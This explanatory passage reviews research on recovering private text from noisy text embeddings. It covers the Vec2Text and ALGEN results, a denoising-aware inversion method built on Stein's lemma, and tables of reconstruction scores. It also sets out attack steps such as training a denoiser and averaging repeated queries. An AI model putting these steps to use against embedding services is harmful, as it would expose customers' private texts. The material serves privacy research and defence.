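Noise of 0.01 looks like a very good defence. It lowers users' search score by 2% and the attacker's reconstruction score by 87%. The loss to users ranged from 0.5% on a collection of Quora questions to 6% on a collection of news articles. At 0.1, search stops working altogether, which fits the ranking example, since noise at that level is several times as long as the embedding. Morris and colleagues tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, so their results don't show how much more noise users could have tolerated.

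In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five of the collections with the original attack models. They found the same trend, and 0.01 was again the best level, but their reconstruction scores were lower throughout. They give the scores for each level only on a graph, so the figures above are more exact.

Seputis and colleagues also tried rounding each value to 8 bits. Averaged over the five collections, the search score fell from 36.8 to 36.6 and the reconstruction score from 50.6 to 21.4. The drop in reconstruction is surprisingly large. Unless a few values in each embedding are far bigger than the rest, 8-bit rounding should change the vector less than noise of 0.001 does, and that noise lowered Vec2Text's reconstruction score by only 10%. They attribute the drop to the loss of fine detail that matters for reconstruction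 but not for search, and warn that an adaptive attacker might recover some of it.

### Why noise protects a text better than the encoder

An attacker trying to copy an encoder can choose his texts and collect millions of embeddings, and errors tend to cancel across them. An attacker trying to read a stolen embedding has only that one vector, and he can't ask the service for another noisy version because he would have to send the text he is trying to discover.

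An attacker who wants to recover text also needs more precision than one who wants to build a surrogate encoder. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, a guess about a German painter had a similarity of 0.99 to the true text but gave the wrong birthday and birthplace. Small errors in the vector can therefore change the details the attacker wants to recover. A surrogate encoder can be useful for search or classification without capturing those details.

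The results in *ALGEN* (2025) are consistent with this argument. Its attack produces rougher reconstructions than Vec2Text, and noise of 0.01 barely affected it. On GTR embeddings, the score for overlap with the true text fell from 37.4 to 34.4, compared with 12.4 for random embeddings. Noise of 0.05 lowered the overlap score to 22.3, but accuracy on a task of judging how two sentences relate also fell, from 60.5% to 46.5%. None of the tested noise levels gave substantial protection against this attack with only a small loss of usefulness.

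*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) also describes balancing privacy and usefulness as difficult with noise, because search tolerates so little of it.

### Removing the noise first

Another reason Vec2Text scored poorly under noise is that Morris and colleagues trained it on clean embeddings. They acknowledge that training with noise might help the attack. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who knows that the service adds Gaussian noise and knows or estimates its size.

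Their attacker never sees a clean embedding. He trains a network that takes a noisy embedding $y=z+\epsilon$, where $z$ is the clean embedding and $\epsilon$ the noise, and returns a correction $r(y)$. Ideally he would minimise the squared distance between the corrected vector and $z$:

$$\lVert y+r(y)-z\rVert^2=\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2+2\,\epsilon\cdot r(y)+\lVert r(y)\rVert^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the network. He can't compute the second because he doesn't know $\epsilon$, but a result called Stein's lemma gives its average for Gaussian noise. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, he can minimise

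$$\lVert r(y)\rVert^2+2\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial y_i}$$

The sum measures how each value's correction changes when that value does. It is negative when the network moves stray values back, so the network lowers its loss by undoing deviations that look like noise. The first part of the loss keeps the corrections small.

The attacker then trains a version of Vec2Text on the cleaned embeddings. With noise of 0.01, Wang and colleagues measured these BLEU scores on two encoders:

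| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings, ordinary Vec2Text | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Noisy embeddings, Vec2Text trained on clean ones | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Noisy embeddings, Vec2Text trained on noisy ones | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Noisy embeddings, cleaned first | 48.8 | 31.5 |

Cleaning recovered more than 70% of the score that the attack reaches without a defence. The same attack, trained for noise of 0.01, still scored 39.7 on GTR-base when the noise was 0.02. It also worked on kinds of text missing from its training data. For example, it scored 48.7 on medical exam questions, compared with 66.9 on clean embeddings.

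Before the researchers tuned it for reconstruction, the denoiser removed only 29% of the squared error on GTR-base and 24% on GTE-base. An honest user could also train a denoiser, but would need many embeddings; Wang and colleagues used up to 7 million texts.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of Vec2Text's failure to the noise that the service also adds to the embeddings of the attacker's own guesses. For example, suppose all clean embeddings have length 1, and the attacker has a stolen embedding of 768 values with noise of 0.01. The attacker has to choose between the true text and a wrong one with a similarity of 0.99 to it. The attacker picks the wrong text about 25% of the time when comparing the stolen embedding with one noisy embedding of each candidate, but practically never when comparing it with clean embeddings of both.

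An attacker can get nearly clean embeddings of his guesses at a customer's text by sending each guess many times and averaging the results, as long as the noise changes between queries. A surrogate encoder could supply those embeddings without further queries, even if the service fixed the noise for each text. Morris and colleagues suggested training a surrogate for inversion, though only to save queries. A surrogate with errors of its own would help less, and nobody seems to have tested one against noisy embeddings. But if it worked, a provider whose noise failed to stop copying of its encoder would also lose some of the protection that the noise gave to customers' texts.
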